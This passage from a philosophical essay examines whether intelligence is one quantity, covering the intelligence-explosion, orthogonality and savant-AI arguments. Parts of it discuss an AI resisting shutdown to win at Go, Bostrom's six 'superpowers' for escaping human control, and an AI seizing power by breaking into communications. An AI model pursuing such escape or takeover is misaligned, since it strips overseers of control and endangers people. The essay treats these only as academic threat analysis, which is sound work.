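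The crucial premise is that gains in G lead to proportionate gains in the ability to build systems with more G. When G is intelligence, Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, and he considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to it. If the first system is 10 percent better than its makers, the second 5 percent better than the first, the third 2.5 percent better than the second, and so on, every generation improves on the last, but all the gains together come to only about 21 percent.

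Chalmers supports proportionality by arguing that small differences in design ability can have large effects. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2022) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether returns stay high over many rounds. Thorstad adds that it isn't obvious that Turing's lead in design ability was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves.

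Thorstad grants that one may be able to restate the argument without referring to general intelligence, and instead attacks its assumptions about growth. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to spend vastly more on it to keep up the pace. Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, so this would still happen if machines did the research.

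Bottlenecks could also slow AI self-improvement. If AI eliminates 90 days of work from a 100-day research project, the project still takes 10 days, however intelligent the AI is. Building power stations and factories may be hard to speed up, and Thorstad thinks even one such obstacle could delay the whole process.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. This evidence has the same weakness as the argument he is trying to refute, because it depends on the choice of scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so when the rating rises linearly, those odds rise exponentially. The figures on drugs and chips are better evidence, because they compare spending with results and don't require a scale of ability.

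In 2022 Thorstad could fairly say that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of AI performance that grew exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. But companies have also been spending far more on computing power and staff, so fast growth doesn't show that AI contributes enough to its own development to sustain an explosion. Machines have also long helped to build machines. *When Machines Improve Machines* points out that engineers already depend on programs that make calculations no human could, and that the result has been continued growth but hardly an abrupt explosion.

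A parody of Good's argument shows how heavily it depends on this premise. A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's discussions suggested defining a superteacher as someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is one thing teachers do, so a superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that brain capacity limits what teaching can achieve. AI designers, by contrast, can change the equivalent of the brain, but that doesn't guarantee proportionate gains.

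Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on the 2010 paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thinks the argument may largely depend on. He adds that great speed and numbers might have nearly the same effect as an intelligence explosion even if returns diminished. A system that could do in one second what hundreds of scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far more powerful than any research institute, whether or not anyone called it more intelligent.

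### Whether other abilities improve too

An explosion in programming ability alone would interest mainly programmers. Chalmers considers it a substantive open question which other capacities would rise with programming ability, and he finds a link with science more plausible than a link with happiness. Programming ability might also have little to do with the ability to make peace or wage war.

Researchers have found a common factor among language models, which is some evidence of a link, but abilities may rise together only because developers work on all of them. That would not weaken this argument much, because, as Chalmers points out, G doesn't have to track H directly, as long as it tracks the ability to build systems with H. An excellent programmer who is a mediocre chemist may still be able to build a system that is excellent at chemistry. If human developers have improved one ability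 after another by working on each, better developers could presumably do the same, provided they could tell whether they were succeeding. This condition may not hold for abilities that are hard to score, such as political judgment.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, rather than diminishing returns or weak links between abilities. People might decide not to build such systems, governments might forbid it, or the systems might not want to create their successors.

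### A few decisive fields

Some predictions don't need an intelligence explosion either. Yampolskiy observes that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, since superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Similarly, Sotos calls a system a "savant" if it greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator and a program that predicts protein shapes both qualify. The philosopher Susan Schneider also uses the word for AI, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe her savants as falling far below people in other areas. She uses them to criticize the assumption that AI must reach human-level general intelligence before it gains superhuman abilities.

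The weaknesses of savant software may not matter if a person works with it. Sotos points out that a human with such software is at least as good as an unaided human in every domain and far better in some. The pair therefore ranks higher under any weighting of the domains, even if the software alone would rank far below people. This assumes that the software doesn't mislead its user or make them lazy.

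Sotos also distinguishes an intelligence from the systems through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and communications. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus he controlled killed a million people in two years. He could not have done that with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos therefore thinks people should worry less about a future superintelligence designing a plague than about malicious humans using savant software to design one, because that could happen sooner.

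He supports this with a calculation. Suppose 3,000 people know how to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilization then has about an even chance of lasting another 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one of these people shortens that period by only 28 days.

However, the conclusion that superintelligence is unimportant depends heavily on the numbers. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year, which makes it as dangerous as about 50,000 of these people. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the period from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than a murderous superintelligence and would come sooner. That may be true, but it is a separate prediction about biotechnology. The calculation still shows that one can estimate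 a danger without ranking anyone's intelligence, since it uses only the number of possible attackers and how likely each is to succeed.

It isn't always clear which fields are decisive. An AI that designed superb weapons but couldn't organize their manufacture would need help from people, who might refuse. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that he thinks would let an AI escape human control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An AI with only one or two of these might be easy to stop. The more abilities a takeover requires, the closer the prediction comes to a claim of general superiority, although it still doesn't require combining the abilities into one measure.

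Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a book that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. In an online supplement to it, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they accept that intelligence is not one-dimensional, that AI may run into bottlenecks, and that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But they say there are levels AI hasn't reached. They argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees, and that humans got to the moon despite their limitations. They see no reason for the limits on AI to lie near the human range.

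The comparison with chimpanzees is a good argument that a decisive lead is possible even when intelligence has many dimensions, but it is less helpful for estimating how big a lead an AI would need. No human got to the moon alone, and a person without tools or companions wouldn't do very well in a chimpanzee's forest. Much of the human advantage comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and shared over generations. AI systems can learn from this knowledge, but the people they would compete with have access to it too, which chimpanzees never did.

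### Changing the meaning of "intelligence"

Some critics argue that the case for AI risk works only because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning during the argument. James Fodor makes this charge against Bostrom's book in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Part 1, he distinguishes three meanings of the word and judges how plausible Bostrom's predictions are under each.

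| Prediction | Ability to do most human mental tasks | A single measurable quantity | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No single meaning makes every prediction likely. Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is one of the things people do. That argument relies on the first meaning, but his equation for the superintelligence's growth treats intelligence as a single quantity. Fodor objects that a collection of separate abilities has no single quantity that could drive its own growth.

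Chalmers's argument is a fairly good reply to this part of the charge, because it needs a number only for the ability to build AI, not for the whole collection of abilities. Fodor could answer that building AI is also a mixture of skills that have to improve in the right balance. A commenter on the post suggests that an AI could improve several things at once. This is possible, but the slowest to improve might then hold back the rest.

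The last two rows of the table concern goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a mind could be excellent at moral philosophy and poetry and still want only paperclips. The same commenter replies that people can understand literature deeply and be talented at moral philosophy and still want terrible things.

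Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, put the charge more formally. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

They think the first premise is about general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but together the premises don't support the conclusion.

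Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They apparently don't expect it to realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about being turned off couldn't also reflect on its goal.

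The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues that the program could consider, as humans can, whether some things matter more than Go. But it would need a standard for judging one goal better than another, and its only standard is how many games it will win. Giving up Go would usually mean winning fewer games, so the program would keep its goal.

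Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-making AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It also offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker agrees. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so gets it the most paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal in every environment. In the weak version, nearly every such pair need only be possible in some environment. A threat like this is a counterexample only to the strong version.

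Häggström also admits that the reply could fail if there are objective moral truths. These would protect people only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, knowing them made it act on them, and they favoured human survival. He doubts that all this holds but can't rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

In an online discussion of the paper *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one participant gives AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's ideal agent with limits on computation, as an example of a superintelligent system whose goal never changes. Another replies that AIXI-tl isn't a good example because it can't reason about its goals at all. People may be better evidence, since they clearly can reflect on their goals, yet different people pursue very different goals for decades. One commenter imagines an American nationalist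 and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. It isn't obvious that either would change sides, because each is attached to a country for reasons of history, not logic.

Müller and Cannon are right that a valid argument has to use one meaning of "intelligent" throughout, but this argument can. If "intelligent" means skilled at achieving goals in a wide range of situations, the second premise is plausible, and the first becomes a prediction about how skilled machines will be, which may be false but isn't ambiguous. Ability is also distinct from motive. A con artist may understand a victim's feelings better than the victim's friends do, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that kind of understanding. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

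*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people sometimes overstate what Bostrom's arguments for the orthogonality thesis show. The arguments show that an intelligent machine need not have humane goals, but people treat them as if they showed that it probably won't. Whether this stronger claim is true depends on how developers train their systems, and no definition of intelligence can establish it.

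### Which claims need an overall ranking

Common claims about powerful AI require quite different comparisons.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI is more intelligent than any human | An overall ranking |
| Governments should defer to AI because it is wiser | An overall ranking that includes moral judgment |
| No human is better than the AI at any intellectual task | Dominance |
| The ability to build AI will explode | One self-amplifying ability |
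| That explosion will transform science | A second ability that rises with the first |
| Software could help someone start a pandemic | One ability, and a person to do the rest |
| An AI could seize power | Enough of several abilities |
| A very capable AI could have harmful goals | No comparison with people |

Good's ultraintelligent machine belongs in the third row, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was hopeless at poetry and conversation could start the same process, so the definition is much more demanding than the argument requires.

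The claim that an AI could seize power depends on whether it can do each necessary thing well enough to overcome the people trying to stop it, not on whether it ranks above them overall. An AI that was a worse strategist than the best general might still win by breaking into the general's communications. Defenders could stop an AI that outscored them on most tests if they controlled its electricity supply and it had no way round that.

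The objection is strongest against the claim that people should defer to AI. An AI's record in mathematics, or even its ability to predict what each policy would do, isn't enough reason for a government to follow the AI's advice on taxes or war, because the government also has to decide how much inequality to accept for more growth. People who weigh these differently will disagree about which adviser is wiser. If no weighting is correct, the claim that an AI is more intelligent than people is not a reason to obey it, though a record of more accurate forecasts may still be a good reason to listen to it.
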